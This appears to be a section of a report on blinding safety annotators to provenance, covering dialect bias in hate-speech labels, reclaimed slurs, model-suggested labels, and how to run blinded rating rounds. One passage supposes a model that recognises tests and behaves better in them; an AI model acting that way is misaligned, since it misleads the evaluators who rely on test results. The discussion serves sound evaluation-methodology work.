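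### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two large collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. Tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, were more likely to carry those labels. A classifier trained on one collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans.

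One possible reason was that annotators had misread the dialect. "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity, gave the first sentence 95% and the second 6%. The people who labelled its training data had seen only the text.

Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of crowd workers, about three quarters of them white. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the text. Another 143 also saw which dialect an AI system had detected, and 81 read the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Each tweet received judgments from five workers in each group. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

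| What annotators saw | Could offend someone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both cues significantly reduced judgments that a tweet could offend someone. Only the race cue significantly reduced the annotators' own offence.

This is the strongest experimental evidence against hiding all provenance. Unlike a trial assessor who doesn't know the treatment, an annotator who doesn't recognise the dialect may misread what the author meant, and withholding the cue would leave the mistake uncorrected. The dialect cue accounted for most of the effect on the first question, which suggests an organiser could correct many misreadings without stating anyone's race. However, the two cues weren't fully separate, because the dialect instructions told workers that dialect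 is strongly associated with race.

### Were the original labels wrong?

Fewer "offensive" labels are an improvement only if the original labels were mistaken, and the experiment had no independent standard for judging that. When Sap and colleagues compared classifiers across dialects, they assumed that tweets in each dialect are equally toxic on average and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

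The instructions make the result harder to interpret. Both groups that received a cue also read that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in African American English or when Black people use them, so they received general information about language use as well as a fact about each tweet. The instructions also warned that workers whose answers differed greatly from what the researchers were looking for might face a limit on further tasks. Some workers may have understood the dialect better, while others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Sap and colleagues also mention that a wish not to appear prejudiced could have influenced the responses.

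An annotator who has learned what a phrase means should stop flagging harmless uses of it but continue to flag threats and insults in the same dialect. An annotator who has become more lenient in general would flag fewer of both. The averages in the table combine harmless and abusive tweets, so they can't show whether annotators understood the dialect better or were more lenient. Labels from fluent speakers of the dialect would have been a useful comparison.

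Some later researchers nevertheless treated the question as settled. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) assumed that the original "abusive" labels were incorrect because annotators who knew the author's dialect and race did not give them. That reasoning is circular if the aim is to find out whether these cues make labels more accurate. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), however, warns that such cues can reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

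Some annotators very plausibly misread the dialect, given examples like "I saw his ass yesterday". The experiment doesn't show how much of the 9- to 12-point drop came from correcting those misreadings.

### The annotators' own beliefs

The effect of a cue about race may also depend on the annotator. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). They also tended to rate harmless posts in African American English as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09.

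In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained slurs or swearwords. Conservative annotators gave posts in African American English higher ratings for offensiveness and racism. The difference in racism ratings was particularly large when a post contained a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves.

The researchers expected white annotators to find the dialect more offensive than Black annotators did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the first study. Hiring annotators of the author's race may therefore be a poor substitute for explaining the dialect.

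Sap and colleagues suggest that annotators associated the dialect with Black authors, and that some reacted to this association. If so, hiding an author's race won't keep prejudice out of the labels, because annotators can still infer race from the dialect. Stating the author's race might help well-meaning annotators but lead hostile ones to judge the text more harshly. Neither this study nor the 2019 experiment tested this, and an average drop in "offensive" labels could hide a rise among prejudiced annotators.

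### Reclaimed slurs

The author's identity matters most for reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express solidarity or pride. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and varied the slur in each. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting posts twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author did not. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an outsider.

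Much of that 67-point gap follows from the labelling rule. The written definition listed nine kinds of harm, such as using a slur pejoratively, that counted only if an outsider committed them. The result therefore mostly shows how annotators applied a rule that mentions the author, and is only weak evidence of how much an author's identity would sway them under a rule that covers only the text.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities and gave them 100 posts for each of three slurs. Annotators judged whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first assuming an in-group author and then an outsider. For two of the three slurs, they tended to want fewer posts reported when they assumed an in-group author.

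But members of the same community often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.18 for in-group authors and 0.15 for outsiders. Dorn and colleagues found much higher agreement, probably in part because their annotators worked from a detailed definition. Chance and colleagues' sample was small and came from networks of people in AI, so the figures may not hold for these communities in general. Still, the results suggest that knowing the author's identity can change labels without making annotators agree about what it implies.

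Some disagreements arose simply because the f-word was British or Australian slang for cigarettes in several posts. Knowing the author's country would settle the meaning in those posts without revealing anything about the author's sexuality.

### Moderation systems now

An AI judge may not use a cue about the author well. Dorn and colleagues told three language models, all now several generations old, that a post's author belonged to the targeted group. The models still flagged many harmless posts. The best F1 score for in-group authors was 0.39, or 0.53 when the prompt also contained four worked examples.

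A more recent review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), argues that moderation systems still rely too heavily on vocabulary. It reports that classifiers label African American English offensive up to twice as often as other English, but that figure comes from the 2019 study and so doesn't describe the latest systems. The new evidence comes from testing five openly available systems in 11 languages on harmful and harmless posts with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

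Two of the three authors work for an online-safety company, and they have not yet tested their proposed remedy, which is to judge what a message does instead of which words it contains. One of their examples shows why annotators might need provenance to do that. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an older sibling planning a surprise present or from an adult stranger grooming a child, so an annotator would need to know who sent the message to whom.

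Sabadin and colleagues also point out that making a system less sensitive to a dialect leaves its speakers less protected from abuse. Annotators who become lenient towards every post in the dialect would have the same effect.

### Labels suggested by a model

An earlier label is another kind of source cue. To save time, organisations increasingly have a model label each case and ask people to review the result. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this changes labels on a subjective task. Its 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations and chose the themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

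In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels presented as "suggested tags", a third saw the same tags described as coming from AI, and a fourth saw them already highlighted on the form. The researchers accepted a label if at least three of the five annotators chose it.

| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
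|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions, and the group that saw plain "suggested tags" had the higher F1 score. Telling people the tags came from AI made little difference. Annotators did not work faster with suggestions, though they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Most groups felt more confident about the task.

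The last row matters most for anyone who uses human labels to evaluate a model. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and its score rose because the human labels used to score it had moved closer to its own. Suppose unaided annotators agree with an AI judge on 140 of the 200 chatbot replies, so its measured accuracy is 70%. Other annotators see the judge's labels first and accept half of the 60 they would otherwise have rejected. They agree with the judge on 170 replies, so its measured accuracy is 85%.

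The suggestions may have improved some labels, since people can overlook a theme that a model identifies. A good test would be to score a different model against the labels annotators produced with GPT-4's help. If those labels were more accurate, a competent second model should score better against them too. Until someone shows this, the 0.79 isn't independent evidence of GPT-4's accuracy.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the annotations seemed to show about the community. Annotators who saw the suggestions found 19 excerpts in which people based their decisions about vaccines on data, while unaided annotators found four.

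These were themes rather than safety labels, and the annotators were crowd workers, so experts judging harm might be less swayed. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) offers some evidence closer to safety work. Hate speech annotators who had previously used a model's hints labelled 500 new samples without them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. The small difference is mildly reassuring, because people who follow the same hints usually agree more. But the check did not measure whether labels had moved towards the hints, and these annotators had already learned the task with the model's help.

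### Who resisted the suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied which people catch a model's mistakes. They asked 2,784 participants to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them. Because the task had correct answers, they could measure accuracy directly.

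About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. Scepticism helped partly because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. With a model that is usually right, it might help much less or even reduce accuracy. The researchers also did not assign attitudes at random, so people who distrust AI may be careful for other reasons.

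Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. The equivalent in safety annotation would be requiring a written reason only from annotators who disagree with the model. Neither financial bonuses nor showing participants three wrong suggestions at the start made a meaningful difference.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Value-laden labels depend heavily on interpreting rules, so human reviewers may be worst at catching errors in these labels, where organisations most need review. But the experiment can't show how much the suggestions lowered accuracy, because every participant saw them.

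### Meaning and verdicts

An earlier label or a note about dialect can change an annotator's mind. The note helps the annotator work out what the text means, but the label only shows what someone else concluded and adds no information about the text unless it comes with reasons.

Annotators can wait to see an earlier label until they have recorded a judgment, but they need information about meaning beforehand, because combining their labels can't correct a misreading they all share.

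An annotator's explanation can contain both a fact and a verdict. In *STAR* (2024), a study of adversarial testing, two annotators rated whether a model had broken a rule. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, an arbitrator read both explanations and also rated the conversation. One explanation might point out a medical error that the other annotator had missed. To inform the arbitrator without swaying them, an organiser could pass on the facts and remove the verdicts, though this would take extra work and the arbitrator could still infer the verdict from some facts.

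### Prompts from adversarial testers

There appears to be no published experiment comparing annotators who were told that a prompt came from an adversarial tester with annotators who were not. The conversations in *STAR* all came from such testers, so they don't allow this comparison. Knowing the source could plausibly lead annotators to judge a reply more harshly because the user was trying to obtain something dangerous, or more leniently because the tester had no intention of using it.

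The closest evidence from people is about context in general. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 crowd workers judged each version. *CASE-Bench* reports that context had a substantial and statistically significant influence on their judgments. But a tester's prompt combines hostile wording with a harmless purpose, and these results don't show which of the two would influence annotators more.

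The evidence on whether AI judges use context is mixed. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge scored the same financial and health advice at about 5 out of 7 for safety without any information about the user, and at about 3 when given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed their evaluations when the context conflicted with their prior view of what is safe. An AI judge that ignores a prompt's origin may therefore be unable to use the information, so its unchanged score wouldn't show that the origin is irrelevant.

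## When is provenance part of what is being judged?

The AI judge that gave the same health advice a lower safety score after reading about a vulnerable user may have been biased, or it may have been correct. Experiments can measure how much a fact about the source changes a label, but how much it should change the label depends on what the organiser wants the label to describe.

### Three things a label can describe

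An annotator given the sentence "Take another two if it still hurts" could be judging the text, the act of saying it, or the system that produced it. The text is short, clear and free of insults, whoever wrote it. Whether saying it is acceptable depends on who is speaking to whom. It may be good advice from a doctor who has just examined the patient, but reckless from a chatbot that knows nothing about the person asking. Judging the system means judging its tendency to say such things, and a single case can't show whether it gives this careless answer once in ten thousand replies or to everybody who mentions pain.

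"Harmful" could refer to the text, the act or the system, and a piece of provenance, such as the user's age, can be irrelevant to one and essential to another. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply seems badly wrong from a mental health screening app, but it may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. An annotator needs to know which product the reply came from to rate whether it was appropriate, but not to rate how clear it is.

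The prompt behind a picture can work in the same way. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to judge images that models had made from adversarial prompts. One prompt was "Red paint over man sleeping". Annotators could read it, but they still cited violence 28 times and marked the picture as not harmful only four times. One commented, "Without the explanations people will think its blood stains." Annotators need the prompt if they are judging whether the model did what the user asked, but if the label is about what a viewer will see, the prompt is irrelevant and may lead them to excuse a gory picture. To find out whether people can get gory pictures by describing blood as paint, a developer has to look at many prompts and pictures together.

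Two questions about the same act can need different facts. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could give up some of their own money to punish people who had acted selfishly. They held people more responsible for following an AI's selfish advice than for following a human's, but punished them no differently.

### The case for hiding the source

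When a label has no answer key, consistency is one of the few things an organiser can check. Suppose two identical replies answer the same question and come from the same kind of product. If an annotator calls one harmful and the other acceptable, at least one label is wrong, even if nobody can say which. Blinding keeps provenance from causing this error, because annotators can't act on a fact they don't have. But this argument assumes that the cases are alike. Two identical tweets may mean different things, so an organiser first has to decide which differences matter.

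Blinding also makes comparisons between systems fairer, both by preventing wrong labels and by keeping annotators from searching one system's replies harder than another's. In a hypothetical comparison, Models A and B each produce 20 bad replies in 100, and some of the faults are easy to miss. Annotators find 60% of the bad replies when they read normally and 90% when they are suspicious. If they can see the models' names, and only Model A's developer has a poor reputation, they will report 18 bad replies from Model A and 12 from Model B. All 30 labels are correct, so checking them would reveal no errors, yet Model A appears to produce 50% more bad replies than Model B. Because annotators find more faults when they are suspicious, they have reason to search both models' replies more carefully, which they can do without the names.

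A model's good reputation can also mislead annotators. Myers and Everett (2026) warn in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* against inferring that an AI is moral because it is intelligent. They accept that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but attribute this largely to developers' safety training rather than to intelligence. An annotator who gave impressive models the benefit of the doubt would therefore often be right for the wrong reason. They would misjudge a capable model that lacked this training, which is where safety labels are most needed.

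A developer's actual safety record is better evidence, but an annotator who lets it influence the label for a single reply counts it twice. A peer reviewer who lets an author's fame influence a review does the same.

### The case for showing it

The best argument against blinding is that readers who don't know the author may assume one. For posts containing reclaimed slurs, Chance and colleagues compared scores from Perspective API, which receives only the text, with the share of annotators who wanted each post reported. For the n-word, the average difference on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.42 when annotators assumed a Black author, but only 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. In effect, the tool scored these posts as if outsiders had written them. Only six people annotated the posts, and the pattern was slightly reversed for the b-word, but the example shows why hiding an author's identity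 isn't always neutral. With a reclaimed slur, a note about the dialect or the author's country may not be enough to prevent a misreading.

Duties also depend on roles. A doctor, a teacher and a friend may each have a duty to answer the same question differently, so an annotator who doesn't know the role can't tell whether someone has neglected a duty. This is a strong reason to tell annotators what a chatbot is for, but a weak reason to tell them who made it, since an organiser can usually describe a product as "a tutor for schoolchildren" without naming the company.

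The difference between testers and real users seems morally important because a dangerous answer can hurt a real user or help them hurt someone else. An organisation that counts injuries needs to know which conversations were real. But if the model couldn't tell a tester from a real user, its reply was equally careless in both cases. An annotator who knows that nobody was in danger might excuse a reply that the model would also have given to someone in danger. If a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, that is a problem with the system. The organiser has to compare labels from tests with labels from real use to find it, but annotators don't need to know which is which.

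Wang and colleagues regard annotators as active contributors to the idea of safety, not passive raters. If that is right, it seems disrespectful to ask for their moral judgment while concealing what they are judging. Annotators may also have reasons to refuse. One participant in Chance and colleagues' study did not feel comfortable labelling posts that mentioned groups they didn't belong to, and others might not want to help a particular company.

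An organiser can meet most of this claim by giving annotators facts about the whole project. The organiser can tell them who is paying, how the labels will be used, that many prompts are hostile, and that some facts are being withheld and why. The organiser can also list the developers whose models are included without saying which reply came from which. An annotator who objects to one developer could then decline the work, but couldn't skip only that developer's replies.

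### The substitution test

An organiser can use a substitution test to decide whether to show each provenance field, since these arguments don't support hiding them all or showing them all. The organiser holds the text fixed, changes one field, and asks whether the written rule then requires a different label.

- If it does in some realistic case, annotators need the field for cases of that kind.
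- If it never does, the organiser can hide it.
- If nobody can tell, the rule is incomplete, and someone should finish it before annotators start work.

This resembles the forensic idea of task-relevant information, but it gives the rule's author something concrete to try. It also requires no annotators. An experiment that swaps the names above a reply shows what annotators do, while the substitution test shows what they should do under the rule. The difference between the two is the part of the change that the rule doesn't justify:

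unjustified change = observed change − required change

In the earlier example, putting Model A's name above a reply instead of Model B's raised the share of harmful labels by 8 percentage points. The rule covered only the text, so it required no change, and all 8 points were error, apart from chance. For reclaimed slurs, the required change may be large. Suppose the rule requires 60 of 100 posts to change from "harmful" to "acceptable" when the author belongs to the targeted group, and annotators change 67. At least seven of those changes are unjustified, and more are if annotators also failed to change some of the 60, so it is better to compare the labels post by post. Dorn and colleagues observed a change of 67 percentage points, but they used the annotators' own labels as the correct ones and had no separate reading of the rule from which to calculate the required change.

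The test works only if one field changes at a time. The experiment on the child's death changed both race and the caretaker, so it couldn't show which had influenced the pathologists. Sometimes the text also reveals the field. One post in Dorn and colleagues' collection uses a slur for a group and then refers to "some of us". If the author were an outsider, that sentence would be false, so changing the author would also change the case.

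### A reclaimed slur

If the label is "contains a slur", the author's identity makes no difference. Under Dorn and colleagues' definition of harm, the author's identity matters for a pejorative slur but not for a post that causes someone reasonable fear of injury, so annotators need to know the author's group for some posts and not others.

Chance and colleagues' annotators seem to have followed a different rule. When they considered a post derogatory, they tended to treat it the same way whoever wrote it, although the study was too small for this result to be statistically significant. An organiser following this rule could show annotators the author's identity only for posts that are not plainly derogatory.

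The organiser also needs to know who the author is, but software may not help much. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then used what it had learned to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. Their system's performance was statistically comparable to that of a strong system without this step. If a guess about identity adds so little, presenting one to annotators as fact is hard to justify.

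### A question about a dose

A user asks a chatbot for the largest safe dose of a painkiller and gets the correct figure with a brief warning. In one version of the case, the user has said they are a nurse on a hospital ward, and in the other they have said nothing about themselves. A rule about accuracy requires the same label for both versions, but a rule about appropriateness may not, because an anonymous user could be a teenager or planning an overdose, and the reply may need a fuller warning.

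The nurse's statement is part of the conversation, so the chatbot had it too. Suppose instead that the organiser knows from account records that the anonymous user is fifteen, but the chatbot didn't have this information. The user's age can't change a label for whether the chatbot behaved reasonably, because the chatbot could act only on the information it had. The age may be decisive, though, if the label is for whether the reply put this user at risk. Annotators who know the age but have to judge the chatbot's behaviour may blame it in hindsight.

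The chatbot can't check that the user is a nurse either, so the rule has to specify whether an unverified claim counts. A developer may care most about how well the reply would serve all the different people who could send the same message, which is a question about the system rather than this user.

### A claim to have feelings

"It hurt when you said that" is equally polite from a person and from a chatbot, but whether it is honest may depend on which of them says it. Earp and colleagues list a likely lack of conscious experience among the ways AI systems differ from people. They also call relationships with chatbots "layered", because the company behind the chatbot shapes what it says. A sentence that would be sincere from a friend could therefore mislead a chatbot's user and encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot.

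A rule against misleading users can apply to a chatbot's claim about feelings even if no one has settled what the chatbot intended. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* points out that chatbots' outputs play the same role in a conversation as a person's contributions. When a user asks for the capital of France and the chatbot writes "Paris", that is an answer, whether or not the chatbot intended to inform anyone.

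Annotators need to know that the author is an AI to apply such a rule. But people disagree about whether an AI could have feelings, so if the instructions ask only whether the statement is honest, the labels will partly reflect each annotator's opinion about machine consciousness. The rule would be better if it stated which claims a chatbot may not make about itself. Annotators would then not have to settle the question themselves, because whoever writes the rule would have openly taken a position on it.

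### One reply, two developers

If two models from different developers refuse in identical words to help forge a prescription, it is hard to think of a defensible rule about the text or the act that would require different labels because of who developed each model. The right labels may differ if one model is used to tutor children and the other to assist pharmacists, but then the annotator needs to know the setting rather than the developer.

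A name can also be a proxy for a technical fact, such as whether a model can search the web. The statement "I searched the web and found nothing" can be true only if the model has that ability. The organiser can again state the fact itself ("this model had no access to the web"). The developer's name is needed only when someone uses the labels to count how often each model fails, and that person need not be an annotator.

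### When the rule itself is prejudiced

An obvious weakness of the substitution test is that it assumes the rule is sound. If a rule classed criticism of the government as harmful when it comes from a foreigner, changing the author's nationality would require a different label. The test would then justify showing nationality to annotators, which would help them discriminate more consistently.

The test can establish only that a field is relevant to a rule. Whoever writes the rule also has to give a reason for including the field, and that reason has to fit the cases the rule covers. The usual reason for treating reclaimed slurs differently is that members of a group can use them to express solidarity, which supports an exception for friendly uses. Dorn and colleagues' definition goes further. It also counts negative stereotypes and unfounded claims about a minority as harmful only when they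 come from an outsider, unless the post also causes fear or defends an oppressive system. Solidarity doesn't explain why a false claim about transgender people should be less harmful from a transgender author. There may be another reason, such as reluctance to police arguments within a minority, but whoever writes the rule would have to state it.

The field may also be only a proxy for what matters. A rule that allows clinicians fuller answers about doses presumably exists because clinicians need those answers for their work and know how to use them. Someone who cares for a dying parent at home may have much the same need without the title. A rule based on need instead of profession would be fairer, though harder to apply.

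One could instead check for prejudice by reversing the groups and asking whether the people who wrote the rule would still accept it. This would reveal the prejudice in the rule about foreigners, at least to those who sometimes live abroad. But it would also count against any exception for reclaimed slurs, since a majority that has never suffered from a slur has nothing to reclaim. Failing this test is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't prove prejudice.

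Blinding can't remove a prejudice from the rule, but people can read and challenge a written rule, unlike a dislike that an annotator keeps private.

### Do machines answer to different norms?

People might object that annotators should always know whether the author is a human or an AI, because the same behaviour can be right for a person and wrong for a machine. The evidence that people think this way is mixed. Chen and Xie (*The Alignment Target Problem*, 2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train with four people on board. Diverting the train would save them but kill a miner on a side track. Each participant judged one of four versions.

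| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible to divert the train | Should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot "programmed by" the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants' judgments of the repairman and the plain robot did not differ significantly on either question. Mentioning the engineers made participants stricter about the robot, by 9 points on the first question and 10 on the second. Both differences were statistically significant.

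Chen and Xie suggest that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. That would be a sensible reason to judge the engineers more strictly, because they are responsible for every future case and not only for this train. In other words, participants in the last group were judging a system. The difference between the two robots is harder to defend, because somebody programs every robot and mentioning the engineers added little that participants couldn't have worked out. The mention may have reminded people of something important, but a considered norm shouldn't depend on a reminder.

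Some participants objected to letting a robot make the decision at all. An AI system that sorted their explanations found this theme in 7.6% of answers about the plain robot and 12.4% about the programmed one. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly reports that people accept AI more readily for calculation than for moral evaluation. Whether an AI should give advice is a legitimate question, but it is separate from whether the advice was bad. An annotation form could ask the two questions separately, so that annotators who object to AI giving advice don't have to mark down the reply to register their objection.

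Judgments about norms also differ from judgments about blame. According to Chen and Xie, thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas, but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. Three earlier studies, reported in Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action. By contrast, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether the agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes the wider evidence as mixed and strongly dependent on context.

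There are good reasons to blame machines differently from people. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that disconnecting a machine doesn't have the same effect as punishing a person, and that responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that develop and use the machine. But it also holds that society can still require machines to follow human norms. A label such as "harmful" usually describes what a reply does, not who is to blame for it, so different standards of blame give annotators no reason to know who or what wrote the reply.

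The best evidence of a different norm comes from *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026). In one of its two experiments, 1,153 British adults rated how socially appropriate it was to split £10 with a stranger in each of 11 ways. Either a person made the split, or a language model did so on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by choosing the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought the shared norm was and not just their own tastes. They rated the model's splits as less appropriate, although the most common answer did not change. In another game, people found it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a human's, but they did not disapprove more when a machine did the rejecting.

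A norm can be widely shared and still be a prejudice. Niszczota and Antoniou mention that people may use a machine to avoid blame for an unfair offer, which could justify the norm. If that is why the ratings fell, they should have fallen most for stingy splits. If they fell just as much for generous splits, that would look more like a dislike of machines.

Other findings look more clearly like bias. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025), three experiments with 804 participants described an AI that had detected suspicious patterns, such as a loan manager who was unusually likely to reject same-sex couples. Participants trusted the AI more, and found it fairer, when its verdict suited their politics. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* cites evidence that people blame AI when doing so serves their own interests. A considered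 norm for machines wouldn't change according to who benefits. People may even apply a standard that they reject when asked about it. Myers and Everett describe research by Stellar and Willer in which participants judged people who had behaved immorally to be less competent, even though they reported that moral character should have no bearing on job performance.

Sometimes the source of advice makes no visible difference. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a moral dilemma, and 49% of those with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human one changed their answer after hearing the adviser's recommendation. However, the human-adviser group had only 21 cadets, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

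An organisation that believes in judging machines by different standards should write those standards and the reason for them into its rule, and show annotators who the author is. If it can't give a reason, it should hide the author. It shouldn't leave each annotator to apply their own standard.

### Which fields to show

The table assumes that the rule contains no special clauses. "Later" means after the annotator has recorded a label or, for facts about the system, when someone adds up the labels. Four disputes affect the entries. People disagree about whether a rule should set different standards for humans and machines, whether it should mention the author's group, and whether a note about dialect corrects misreadings or just makes annotators more lenient. Some people will also want annotators to treat a tester's prompt differently even if the model couldn't.

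| Field | Judging the text | Judging the act | Judging the system | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI author | Hide | Show if the rule sets a different standard (disputed) | Later | Matters for claims about feelings, but not for wording |
| Model and developer | Hide | Hide | Later | Needed only to group the labels |
| Real user or tester | Hide | Hide (disputed) | Later | The model often couldn't tell, but failure rates in tests and real use differ |
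| What the model knew about the user | Hide | Show | Show | Can change which reply is appropriate |
| What the model did not know about the user | Hide | Hide, unless the label is about risk to this user | Later | Invites hindsight about the model's behaviour |
| Group membership of a post's author | Hide | Show for ambiguous slurs (disputed) | Not applicable | Can change what the words do |
| Dialect or country | Show (disputed) | Show (disputed) | Show (disputed) | Helps annotators understand the words |
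| Purpose of the product | Hide | Show | Show | Duties depend on the role |
| Earlier labels | Later | Later | Later | Another person's or model's verdict, not a fact about the case |
| Hypothesis and side of the comparison | Hide | Hide | Hide until the labels are final | No labelling rule depends on them |

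## How is a blinded labelling round run?

In an invented example, an organisation wants to compare how often two models give harmful answers to questions about medicines. It has 400 replies, 200 from Model A and 200 from Model B. Each model is used in two products, a reference tool for pharmacists and a public app that teenagers also use, and half of its replies come from each. The organisation does most of the work of blinding before any annotator reads a reply.

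### Settling the rule and sorting the fields

The organiser first writes down whether "harmful" describes the text, the act or the system. In the example it describes the act, so annotators judge whether the answer was acceptable in the product that gave it.

The labelling rule must also specify what it covers. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting mental health crises, annotators label only what the writer of a post has personally experienced, so "My friend was choked by her husband" gets no label. Without that instruction, two careful annotators could label the post differently, and blinding would not resolve their disagreement.

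A trial run can find such gaps. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study of diabetes counselling, six specialists rated answers written by a chatbot and by one another. The researchers clarified two of the six rating criteria during the rating. Raters may score by different rules before and after such a clarification.

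*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice on simulated patients made a model better at psychiatric intake, the first interview with a new patient. Before scoring any real transcripts, the evaluating psychiatrists each scored five practice ones, ranging from poor to good, and then spent 90 minutes on a video call comparing scores and agreeing on borderline cases. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a session of the same length and still disagreed, so such sessions may correct misreadings of a rule without removing differences in outlook.

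Once the rule is final, the organiser applies the substitution test to each provenance field and decides whether annotators see it from the start, after their first label, or not at all. In the example, they see the user's question from the start. The product matters to the rule, because pharmacists can use fuller answers about doses than teenagers can, but knowing the product may also influence how annotators read a reply, so they learn it after their first label. They never learn which model produced the reply, who developed the model or what the organisation expects to find.

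### Who keeps the key

One person should keep the key, the table that links each reply's code to its model, product and other hidden fields. That person should not label replies, analyse the results or have a stake in them.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes how researchers blinded 108 cases, produced by three systems that each answered 36 clinical scenarios. The researchers gave each case a random code, shuffled the cases and stored the key as a separate record. They used a fixed seed, a starting number that makes a computer produce the same "random" order every time. This lets an auditor check the shuffle, but anyone with both the seed and the original list can reconstruct the order, so the custodian should keep the seed with the key.

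The analyst can work blind as well. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The statistician planned the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Analysts also make choices, such as how fast a rating must be to be discarded as careless (under ten seconds in this study), and an analyst who could see the names might prefer a cut-off that helped a favourite system.

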